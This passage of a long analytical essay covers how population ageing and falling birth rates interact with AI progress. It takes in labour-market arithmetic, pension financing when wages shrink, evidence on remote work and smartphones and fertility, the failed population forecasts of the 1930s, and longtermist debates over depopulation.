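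The OECD was more worried about ageing, and warned in 2025 that AI is "by no means a substitute or silver bullet" for missing workers. If productivity keeps growing at its current rate, the OECD expects growth in output per head in its member countries to slow from 1 per cent a year before the pandemic to 0.6 per cent a year between 2024 and 2060. It recommends bringing more women, older people, migrants and young people into work, which it thinks could offset most of the slowdown.

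The slowdown amounts to 0.4 percentage points a year. The OECD separately estimates, in a figure cited by Karger and colleagues, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points to yearly productivity growth over a decade in the most exposed countries. Even the low end would cancel the slowdown while the gain lasted. Acemoglu expects a far smaller gain of about 0.07 points a year. The OECD's warning is more persuasive about particular jobs than about average growth. In April 2025, one in four service companies in the euro area reported that staff shortages were limiting their output, even as other people were losing their jobs.

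The OECD also links slow growth to unrest, on the grounds that social discontent has risen since growth slowed in the 1970s. Many other things have changed since then, so this is weak evidence that slow growth caused the discontent.

### How fast workers leave and machines arrive

A workforce that shrinks by 1 per cent a year loses 18 per cent in 20 years. AI is improving on a much shorter timescale. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), the evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, based on how long the tasks would take a skilled person. That length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and METR estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year.

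Some of the survey's forecasts may therefore already be out of date. In its slow scenario, AI would by 2030 handle half of all freelance software jobs that take a person one day. AI seems close to or past that level in 2026, though robots have further to go.

Jobs disappear more slowly than AI improves, because a system that fails half the time needs somebody to check its work and companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. The economists in the survey often mentioned electricity and the personal computer, which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. The effect on workers depends on how many jobs disappear each year compared with how many people retire.

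Suppose careers last 40 years and the workforce shrinks steadily by 1 per cent a year. Each year, about 3 per cent of workers retire, and young people starting work make up about 2 per cent of the workforce.

| Jobs lost each year | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1% | Every young person can find a job |
| 2% | Nobody has to be dismissed, but half of the young people find no opening |
| 3% | Nobody has to be dismissed, but employers hire no one |
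| More than 3% | Employers dismiss people as well |

A shrinking workforce offsets the loss of about 1 per cent of jobs a year. If jobs disappear faster than that, retirements still protect people who already have jobs, but at the expense of those looking for their first one. Hyundai would face this trade-off if it replaced its retiring workers with robots.

The economists' forecast is well within that limit. Losing 4.2 points of participation by 2050 means AI pushes about 0.3 per cent of the labour force out of work each year. A country like South Korea could absorb this easily, at least in total. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that American unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within five years. Starting from about 4 per cent, that would put an additional 1 to 3 per cent of the workforce out of work every year. Even a rapidly ageing country could not absorb that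 without harming the young.

### Too many office workers and too few carers

Totals also don't show whether the people who lose work can do the jobs that need filling. The economists in the survey expect employment to grow most in personal care, other personal services, health care and the armed forces, and to fall among clerks, machine operators and assembly workers. If AI advances rapidly, they expect care and service jobs to rise from 46 per cent of the American labour force to 57 per cent by 2050, and industrial and skilled manual jobs to fall from 13 to 8 per cent. Because a smaller share of adults would be working, care and service workers would rise only from about 29 to 31 in every 100 adults, and manual workers would fall from 8 to 4.

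For care, the AI experts expected a smaller rise, to just under 50 per cent, and the public expected a fall to 42 per cent. The outcome depends largely on robots. Those used in Japanese nursing homes made the work easier but did not reduce the number of staff needed.

A shortage of workers best offsets job losses from automation when both affect the same occupation in the same place. If a third of a town's bookkeepers are about to retire and software can do a third of the bookkeeping, hardly anyone suffers. But if software replaces junior office staff in a capital city while a nursing home in a shrinking region can't find carers, the country has unemployment and a labour shortage at the same time. To take the care jobs, the office staff would have to move, retrain and probably accept lower pay.

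Early evidence suggests that AI may be reducing employment among young office workers, but the findings are mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was no greater in firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. A third study found that the overall mix of American occupations had barely changed.

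Retraining could help, and about 72 per cent of the economists supported it, compared with 37 per cent for a universal basic income and 14 per cent for a government job guarantee. In an American programme for people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition, retraining raised total earnings by more than $18,000 per person and paid for itself. It is less likely to move a 23-year-old graduate into care work, because the obstacle is usually low pay rather than a lack of skill.

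If AI closed off entry-level office work, the political effects could be out of proportion to the number of jobs lost, because the losers would be educated young people in cities who had expected good careers. Turchin counts the frustration of such people as elite competition. An ageing country has fewer of them, but they would also be paying for more pensioners.

### Pensions when wages are a smaller share of income

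Payroll contributions come only from wages, so their rate depends on how income is divided between workers and owners. The pay-as-you-go formula can be rewritten as

contribution rate = (pensions ÷ output) ÷ (wages ÷ output)

If pensions cost 12 per cent of output and wages are 60 per cent of it, funding pensions entirely from wages requires a contribution rate of 20 per cent. If wages fall to 40 per cent of output and pensions still cost 12 per cent, the rate rises to 30 per cent.

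Whether contributions bring in less money depends on how fast output grows. If the wage share falls from 60 to 40 per cent, output has to rise by half to keep total wages unchanged. In Benzell and colleagues' fastest scenario, American output in 2100 is more than twice what it would be with slow automation, so total wages are about 37 per cent higher despite their much smaller share. Chinese output is 39 per cent higher, but total wages are about 6 per cent lower, so the same contribution rate would raise less money.

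The table shows the resulting tax rates in 2100. The economists cap the payroll tax at 45 per cent and cut pensions when that is not enough.

| In 2100 | Recent pace | 4 times faster | 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| US payroll tax | 28% | 31% | 38% |
| China's payroll tax | 38% | 44% | 45%, with pensions cut |
| Western Europe's payroll tax | 43% | 45%, with pensions cut | 45%, with pensions cut |
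| US taxes on households, share of income | 47% | 40% | 26% |
| China's taxes on households | 44% | 38% | 26% |
| Western Europe's taxes on households | 57% | 50% | 36% |

Households pay far less tax overall even as the payroll tax rises. Benzell and colleagues attribute this to faster growth. Part of the difference is probably a shift in who pays, because their measure of household taxes leaves out corporate taxes, which bring in more when profits grow. Either way, these countries could afford their pensions, but the payroll tax would be the wrong way to fund them.

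The American payroll tax rises despite higher total wages because the model ties pensions to income per head, which includes profits. A different rule would change the result. Suppose output doubles from 100 to 200 while wages rise from 60 to 80, and the numbers of workers and pensioners stay the same. Pensions that started at 12 would rise to 24, or 30 per cent of wages, if they kept up with output. They would rise to 16, or 20 per cent, if they kept up only with wages, and stay at 12, or 15 per cent, if they rose only with prices. Under either of the last two rules, pensioners, like workers, would fall behind the owners of capital.

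The other remedy is to tax something besides wages. Benzell and colleagues conclude that pensions will need taxes on consumption or capital if automation is fast. France already pays about a third of its pension bill from sources other than contributions, so such a change need not be radical. Karger and colleagues review economic research that includes proposals to tax income from capital at the same rate as income from work, pay everyone an income whether or not they work, and set up public investment funds that would own a share of the machines.

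Capital can move abroad, so a country that taxed its machines heavily might end up with fewer of them. In the model, low corporate taxes are one reason capital flows to the United States. Buildings and land cannot move, so they are easier to tax, but they may not be where the new profits are. A tax on consumption is harder to avoid and also falls on pensioners, who would pay for part of their own pensions. But it would miss profits that go abroad, and in this model foreigners own more than half of the capital in the United States by 2100, even with slow automation. A public investment fund would collect some of the profits directly, but the state would have to buy the shares before they become expensive.

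Fast automation could therefore change the political conflict over who pays for the retired. In France and Germany, the argument has been over how much workers should pay. If most income went to owners of capital, it would be over whether those owners, many of them old themselves, should pay instead.

### Does technology lower births?

Both the model and the survey take future births as given, but technology may also affect how many children people have. The most encouraging evidence concerns remote work. In *Work from Home and Fertility*, Davis, Aksoy and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in 38 countries and added the number of children each respondent had to the number they planned to have. This total was 0.32 children per woman higher for couples in which both partners worked from home at least one day a week than for couples in which neither did, after adjusting for age, education and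 other differences.

Parents may look for jobs that let them work at home, so the comparison cannot show that remote work causes births. The researchers therefore asked American women aged 20 to 39 how a lasting gain or loss of the option to work remotely would affect the number of children they planned to have. Gaining the option raised the number by 0.15, and losing it lowered the number by 0.10. A third test compared occupations and states before and after the pandemic. Where the share of advertised jobs offering remote work rose by 10 percentage points, women's yearly birth rate rose by 4.5 per cent.

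If this last result is causal, the spread of remote work since the pandemic added about 68,000 American births in 2024, or nearly 2 per cent of the total. In an earlier version of the study, Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues (2026) estimated that Japan and South Korea could raise their fertility by 4 to 5 per cent if remote work became as common there as in the English-speaking countries. That would lift South Korea's 2025 rate of 0.80 to about 0.84.

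Some of the extra births might have happened later anyway, as with the government policies that Geruso and Spears reviewed. Reason's *Research Suggests People Who Work From Home Are Having More Babies* cites a study that found a lasting 10 per cent rise in births in Norway during the pandemic, but the country's fertility rate fell from 1.55 in 2021 to 1.41 in 2022. AI could also undo the benefit, because work that people can do at home on a computer is often the easiest to automate.

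Smartphones seem to have had the opposite effect. From June 2007 to February 2011, Apple sold the iPhone in the United States only through the phone company AT&T, so people in areas with poor AT&T coverage had little reason to buy one. Myers and Hooper (2026), in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, compared births in counties with good and bad coverage. Access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5 to 8 per cent among women aged 15 to 19 and by 3.2 to 6.6 per cent among those aged 20 to 24, with smaller effects at older ages. They estimate that the iPhone's spread explains a third to a half of the 22 per cent fall in the American birth rate since 2007. Surveys suggest young people saw one another less in person and had less sex.

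Jenn Dowd, in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, objects that the counties with good coverage were much more urban and prosperous to begin with, and doubts that statistical adjustment can fully correct for this. Axios' *The iPhone lowered the birth rate, new paper finds* (2026) also notes that the researchers cannot completely rule out other differences. The researchers' partial answer is that coverage by Verizon and Sprint, rival networks that could not sell the iPhone, had no such effect. Those networks presumably also favoured cities, so a general urban trend should have appeared in their coverage areas too.

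A different problem, raised in Marginal Revolution's *New paper on the iPhone and fertility* (2026), is that the study cannot distinguish births that never happen from births that happen later. This matters because the effect is largest among teenagers, who have decades left to have children. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), in *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era*, think smartphones reduced the unplanned time together in which most unintended teenage pregnancies begin. Few people would regard that part of the decline as a loss. In a second paper, *Wide and Shallow*, they use a theoretical model to argue that digital technology also weakens the close relationships that lead to marriage and children, and attribute 43 per cent of the American decline since 2007 to it.

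Smartphones cannot explain the whole fall in birth rates, because most of it happened before smartphones existed. South Korea's fertility was already very low before the iPhone went on sale there in 2009, and its recent rebound came when nearly every young Korean had a smartphone.

AI might lower births by making jobs less secure. *Clash of Career and Family* (Del Bono, Weber and Winter-Ebmer, 2012) found that Austrian women who lost their jobs when a firm closed had 5 to 10 per cent fewer children over the next few years, mainly because women in professional careers postponed or gave up having them. If AI makes such careers uncertain for a whole generation, the effect could be larger, since people may delay having children even if they never lose a job. However, *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella) found that the areas of the United States with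 the most industrial robots had more divorce and cohabitation but no change in overall fertility, because births outside marriage made up for fewer births within it.

There is less evidence on AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners. In a 2025 survey by the American charity Common Sense Media, 72 per cent of teenagers had tried one. A four-week experiment by MIT and OpenAI researchers with about 1,000 adults found that people who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialised less with other people, though this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. Nobody has shown an effect on births. Companions became popular only after 2022, and most of the teenagers who use them are at least a decade below the usual age for having a first child in rich countries.

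## Forecasts over centuries, from the 1930s to longtermism

Nobody can yet tell how AI companions will affect births ten years from now, so forecasts for the next three centuries deserve considerable caution. Demographers and economists also made long-range forecasts about low fertility in the 1930s, and most turned out badly wrong.

### The population scare of the 1930s

*Subreplacement Fertility in the West before the Baby Boom (1900-1940)* (Van Bavel, 2008) finds that fertility was below replacement in many Western countries for ten to twenty years between 1920 and 1940. By the 1920s more than half of Europeans lived in such a country, according to Works in Progress' *Understanding the Baby Boom*, and Britain's total fertility rate was 1.79 in 1935. In a 1934 article quoted by UnHerd, the novelist Aldous Huxley asked whether depopulation would proceed "to the point of extinction or military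 annihilation".

The most famous projections came from the British demographer Enid Charles. She calculated that if birth and death rates in England and Wales kept falling as fast as Swedish birth rates had fallen between 1921 and 1931, the population would drop from 40.6 million in 1935 to 17.4 million in 2000 and 4.4 million in 2035 (Macfarlane, 2021, *Enid Charles*). Under milder assumptions, she projected a population of about 19 to 34 million for 2035.

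John Maynard Keynes worried less about extinction than about unemployment. In a lecture in February 1937 he asked whether businesses would still invest as much as people wanted to save once the population stopped growing. O'Rourke (2015), in *Economic Impossibilities for our Grandchildren?*, sets out the reasoning. If capital stays at a constant multiple of yearly output, it has to grow as fast as output does, so

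net investment ÷ output = (*n* + *g*) × (*K* ÷ *Q*)

where *n* is the growth rate of the population, *g* is the growth rate of output per head, and *K* ÷ *Q* is capital relative to yearly output. Keynes put *K* ÷ *Q* at about 4 and saving at 8 to 15 per cent of output. Investment could then absorb the saving only if *n* + *g* was between 2 and about 4 per cent a year. With a constant population, output per head would have to grow that fast by itself. If it grew by only 1 per cent, firms would invest 4 per cent of output while people tried to save at least 8 per cent, and the missing spending would leave workers idle.

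Keynes did not think this was inevitable, and The Spectator (1937) remarked that week on his "positive optimism" about some effects of a falling population. He thought the fall could raise living standards if governments lowered interest rates and made incomes more equal, so that people spent more.

The American economist Alvin Hansen made a similar argument in a lecture the following year. His *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (1939) estimated that population growth had been responsible for about 40 per cent of investment in western Europe in the late nineteenth century and 60 per cent in the United States. With fewer new households needing homes and no empty land left to settle, Hansen expected "secular stagnation", meaning feeble recoveries, long depressions and a permanent core of unemployment. He feared that mass unemployment would eventually lead to a regimented economy,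 and that very large public spending might do the same more slowly. He was not sure that democracy would survive. His preferred remedy was faster technological progress.

Alva and Gunnar Myrdal warned in *Crisis in the Population Question* (1934) that Sweden's population would age and shrink unless the state paid part of the cost of raising children. Their proposals for families helped shape the Swedish welfare state.

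### How the baby boom proved them wrong

The Wanganui Chronicle's *Population of England* (November 1945) reported another warning from London, that England and Wales might have only 14 million people within a century unless interwar trends reversed. The trends were already reversing, and in the United States 76 million babies were born in the 18 peak years of the baby boom, 30 million more than in the 18 years before.

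The table compares three forecasts from the 1930s with what happened. The second comes from the demographer Grace Leybourne, whose figures the British socialist Edgar Hardcastle later checked. The third comes from the forecasts that Hansen cited.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Population of England and Wales in 2000 | 17.4 million | about 52 million |
| Population of Great Britain in 1961 | 39.4 million | 51.35 million |
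| US population growth in the 1940s | about 5 million | about 19 million |

Immigration and longer lives account for part of the British gap, but most of it comes from unexpected births. In Sweden, the fertility rate rose from about 1.7 in the mid-1930s to about 2.6 in 1945. The Myrdals' reforms probably did not cause this rise, since births also rose in countries without similar reforms, and Sweden introduced its general child allowance only in 1948.

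The economists' forecasts failed for somewhat different reasons. O'Rourke finds that the baby boom prevented the stagnation Hansen had predicted for the United States, while in Britain a sharp acceleration in technological progress mattered far more than the modest rise in population growth. He also finds that British unemployment has tended to be lower in periods when *n* + *g* was higher, so the mechanism may be sound even though the prediction was wrong. But there are only a few periods to compare, and something else may explain the pattern.

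### Could births surprise everyone again?

The case for another long decline is stronger than it was in 1935. By then, fertility had been below replacement for at most about twenty years, mostly in the West. In Japan it has now been below replacement for fifty years, and two-thirds of people live in countries where it is below replacement. Rates near one child per woman are also much further from replacement than Britain's 1.79. The baby boom depended on couples marrying younger at a time when contraception often failed, a combination that would be hard to repeat.

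Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, two economists at the University of Texas at Austin, point to better evidence as well. In an interview by Oppenheimer (2025), in *Making the Case for People*, Spears had to explain why anyone should trust his forecast when Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction of disaster from overpopulation had failed. He answered that researchers now know far more about past and current birth rates.

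That knowledge covers the level of births, but its causes are understood little better than they were in the 1930s. Scholars now usually blame the interwar slump in births on the Depression and the threat of war, but *Low fertility and unemployment during interbellum* (Van Bavel, 2012) notes that demographers at the time blamed economic growth and rising living standards. Their explanation resembles Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's "modernity itself", but the baby boom that followed coincided with some of the fastest growth in living standards ever recorded.

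*With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) contains an earlier version of their count of countries without a recovery, in which none of 27 countries had recovered. That count starts with women born in 1950, so it leaves out the mothers of the baby boom. Women born in England and Wales in 1920 had an average of 2.0 children, and those born in 1935 had 2.4. Completed family size has therefore made at least one large recovery, though from a level only slightly below replacement.

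Geruso and Spears also note that the UN's 1968 projection of the world population in 2000 was only 4.6 per cent off. This impressive accuracy owes much to population momentum, which makes totals predictable for a few decades but does not help over three centuries. The statisticians Raftery and Ševčíková, whom they cite, estimate a 90 per cent chance that world fertility will stay below replacement until 2300. That estimate is probably too high, because a model based on past birth rates can hardly account for causes that have never operated before.

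### Three stick figures

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority of our time. It rests partly on how many people might live in the future. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill draws rows of stick figures that each stand for ten billion people. If Earth's population stayed at ten billion for the next 500 million years, a full drawing would need about five million figures.

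Geruso and Spears reply that with American birth rates it would need three. They follow the UN's central projection to 2100 and then assume every country moves to a fertility rate of 1.66, the American rate in 2020. Fewer than 30 billion more people would then ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far.

The reason is that the decline compounds. At 1.6 children per woman and a replacement rate of 2.1, each generation is 76 per cent as large as the last (1.6 ÷ 2.1). After ten generations, or about 300 years, the population would be 7 per cent of its original size ((1.6 ÷ 2.1)¹⁰). Today's 8.2 billion people would become about 540 million, roughly the world population in 1600. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, along with the year in which Geruso and Spears expect births to fall below 10 million, compared with about 140 million in 2022.

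| Fertility rate | Each generation relative to the last | Left after ten generations | Births fall below 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 86% | 21% | 2660 |
| 1.66 | 79% | 10% | 2445 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 3% | 2345 |
| 1.2 | 57% | 0.4% | 2280 |
| 1.0 | 48% | 0.06% | 2270 |

They say these differences hardly matter to a longtermist, because the total number of future lives is tiny in every case. But the first and last rows are nearly four centuries apart, so there is far more time for something to change if fertility settles at 1.8.

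### Is a small population in danger?

Geruso and Spears are concerned about stagnation or extinction rather than unrest. Some protection, such as a rocket that deflects an asteroid, costs the same whether it protects ten million people or ten billion. If average income is the same, a 0.1 per cent tax on the larger population raises twice as much as a 50 per cent tax on the smaller one. A small population also has fewer specialists, perhaps too few to develop something like the mRNA vaccines against COVID, and it finds fewer new ideas, as in Jones's model.

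A population of ten million is still very far off, though. If people live to 85, ten million births a year sustain about 850 million people, as many as were alive in the late eighteenth century. Geruso and Spears compare the number of births to that of 800 BCE, when far fewer people were alive because lives were so short. At a fertility rate of 1.66, the population would take another 19 generations, or nearly six centuries, to fall from 850 million to ten million.

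In the 2023 draft, Geruso and Spears wrote of a possible decline to "a few million or few hundred million" people over a few centuries. Geruso's *Depopulation and Longtermism*, which summarizes the published chapter, gives only the higher figure. Several hundred million people with modern knowledge would be poorer than they might have been but not close to extinction. Geruso and Spears also leave out dangers that depend on population size. A smaller population might include fewer people able to start a nuclear war or engineer a pandemic.

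Their book *After the Spike* (2025) argues more broadly that good lives are valuable in themselves, and that in the long run a stable population would be better than one that shrinks generation after generation. It does not call for anyone to have a huge family. On this view, delay is harmful because, at 1.6 children per woman, each generation that passes before fertility returns to replacement lowers the eventual stable population by about a quarter.

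### Groups that keep having large families

Evolutionary theory suggests that low fertility might correct itself. Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued in 2019 that people from large families tend to have more children than average, for genetic or cultural reasons. Such families make up a growing share of each generation, so average fertility should eventually rise. They concluded that the world population would grow larger than the UN expected.

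The outcome depends heavily on what share of children stay in the high-fertility group. Suppose that 2 per cent of people belong to a group whose women have four children on average, and that all other women, including those who leave the group, average 1.6. With a replacement rate of 2.1, the group grows only if it keeps more than 52.5 per cent of its children (2.1 ÷ 4).

| Children who stay in the group | What happens to the whole population |
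|---|---|
| All | Falls to 57% after three generations, then passes its original size in the sixth |
| 60% | Falls to 28% after nine generations, then grows |
| 50% | Keeps shrinking |

Geruso and Spears doubt that any group will keep its fertility high for long. They write that high fertility used to mean six children, now means about 2.5 and may soon mean 1.8. Spears told Oppenheimer that people who mention the Amish forget the Catholics of Quebec, who stopped having very large families within a few decades. Studies find only a weak link between parents' fertility and their children's. One that Geruso and Spears cite estimates that fertility differences between families raise the average rate by about 4 per cent in low-fertility populations, which would lift a rate of 1.6 to only about 1.66. In a simulation they also cite, a high-fertility minority took around seven centuries to have a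 major effect on the world.

These are good reasons not to count on a recovery this century. They are weaker over many centuries, because population size then depends less on the average family than on whichever group best keeps its members and a high birth rate. The Amish number about 400,000 and have been doubling roughly every 20 years. If they could keep that up, they would pass a billion around 2250. They would run out of cheap farmland long before then, and nobody knows whether their way of life could survive in cities. *Demographic Collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people who leave such groups have fewer children afterwards, so selection might make later generations more inclined to stay.

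Attitudes might change in the rest of the population too. In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, Karpf criticises Spears and Geruso for dismissing the possibility that future generations will, on their own, come to want more children. They reply to this kind of objection that no known force pushes fertility towards two, and that Japan's fertility has not returned to that level in half a century. Even so, their forecast depends on low fertility lasting for centuries. Three hundred years ago most women could not vote, own much property or control how many children they had, and the institutions of 2326 may differ from ours just as much.

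### Hanson's pause in innovation

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects innovation to come almost to a halt as the world economy shrinks, because fewer people will be trying new things and the markets for whatever works will be smaller. The pause could last for centuries, until high-fertility groups such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews have grown large enough for the population to rise again. Their descendants might not share the values of today's liberal societies, or want the same technology.

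The simplest version of Jones's model gives this some support. If the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year for ever, all future progress adds up to no more than a hundred years of progress at today's rate. But progress slows gradually, so the first century still brings about 63 years' worth, which leaves income about 30 per cent lower than with a constant population. In the version where ideas get harder to find, income after a century is only about a tenth lower. A pause is therefore a danger for the twenty-second century and later rather than for people working today.

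Hanson accepts that AI able to do all human work would prevent the pause, but doubts it will arrive in time. Geruso and Spears made a similar point in 2023, writing that "depopulation could win the race". After AI's recent successes in research, technology looks much more likely to win than it did then, though some research tasks still need people.

### Do falling births deserve priority?

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its members usually judge a problem by how large it is, how many people already work on it and how easily more effort could solve it. On the movement's forum, *Demographic Collapse* argues that falling births should be a priority because cities and pension systems depend on growth, and because effective altruists have so few children that their values may die out. The evidence for the second claim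 is mostly anecdotal, and children often reject their parents' values.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell opened another forum discussion by claiming that depopulation is bad (Chappell 2025, in *Debate*). *Longtermism, Animals and Depopulation* argues instead that a moderately low, stable population would be best if animal suffering is also counted. The dispute is partly about ethics, so better forecasts will not settle it. Someone who thinks that additional happy people make the world better has much more reason to worry about low birth rates than someone who cares only about how well existing people live.

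The advocates also disagree about whether anyone can help. *Demographic Collapse* calls the problem highly tractable. Geruso and Spears, however, think no government has a policy that works, so they ask for research first. They compare the situation to climate science in the 1960s, when researchers understood the danger but not the remedy.

Their request seems reasonable, because research is cheap and could take decades. Diverting large sums from risks that could cause harm this century is harder to justify. *Demographic Collapse* concedes that depopulation will not matter if humanity fails to make advanced AI safe.

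### When a fast trend may overtake a slow one

A forecast that extends today's birth rates to 2445 assumes that nothing else will transform the world first. If there were only a 1 per cent chance each year that AI became able to do all the work of human researchers, the chance that this had still not happened by 2445 would be about 1.5 per cent (0.99⁴¹⁹). The real annual chance will not be constant, but even slow AI progress makes such a long wait unlikely.

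Forecasters can deal with this by making a separate forecast for each path that AI might take and weighting the results:

chance of an outcome = sum of (chance of each AI scenario × chance of the outcome in that scenario)

Suppose a forecaster is estimating the chance that fewer than a billion people will be alive in 2400. The forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance to AI progress stalling for good, and a 60 per cent chance to such a small population if it does. The stalled scenario contributes 12 percentage points (0.2 × 0.6). In the other 80 per cent of cases, AI transforms the economy. It might free parents from most paid work and housework, replace human company, or kill a large part of humanity. If the forecaster can only narrow the chance of a small population in these cases to between 10 and 50 per cent, they contribute 8 to 40 points, and the total is anywhere from 20 to 52 per cent.

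New birth statistics would narrow that range very little. If bad figures raised the 60 per cent to 80 per cent, the total would rise by only four percentage points. Evidence about how AI affects families and whether people keep control of it would matter far more.

Separate scenarios also show which worries depend on AI. In the stalled scenario, Jones's ceiling on income and Hanson's pause are serious possibilities. If machines take over research, both largely disappear, but governments still have to fund pensions from something other than wages. The weights on the scenarios need to be revised regularly, because a year of AI progress can now change them more than a decade of births.

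Over shorter periods, forecasters can treat the number of potential workers as almost fixed, apart from migration, and vary only what machines can do, because nearly everyone who will be working in 2045 is already alive. For 2100 they need scenarios for both births and AI. Charles did something similar for births in the 1930s when she calculated several projections from different assumptions, though the one people remember is a population of 4.4 million.
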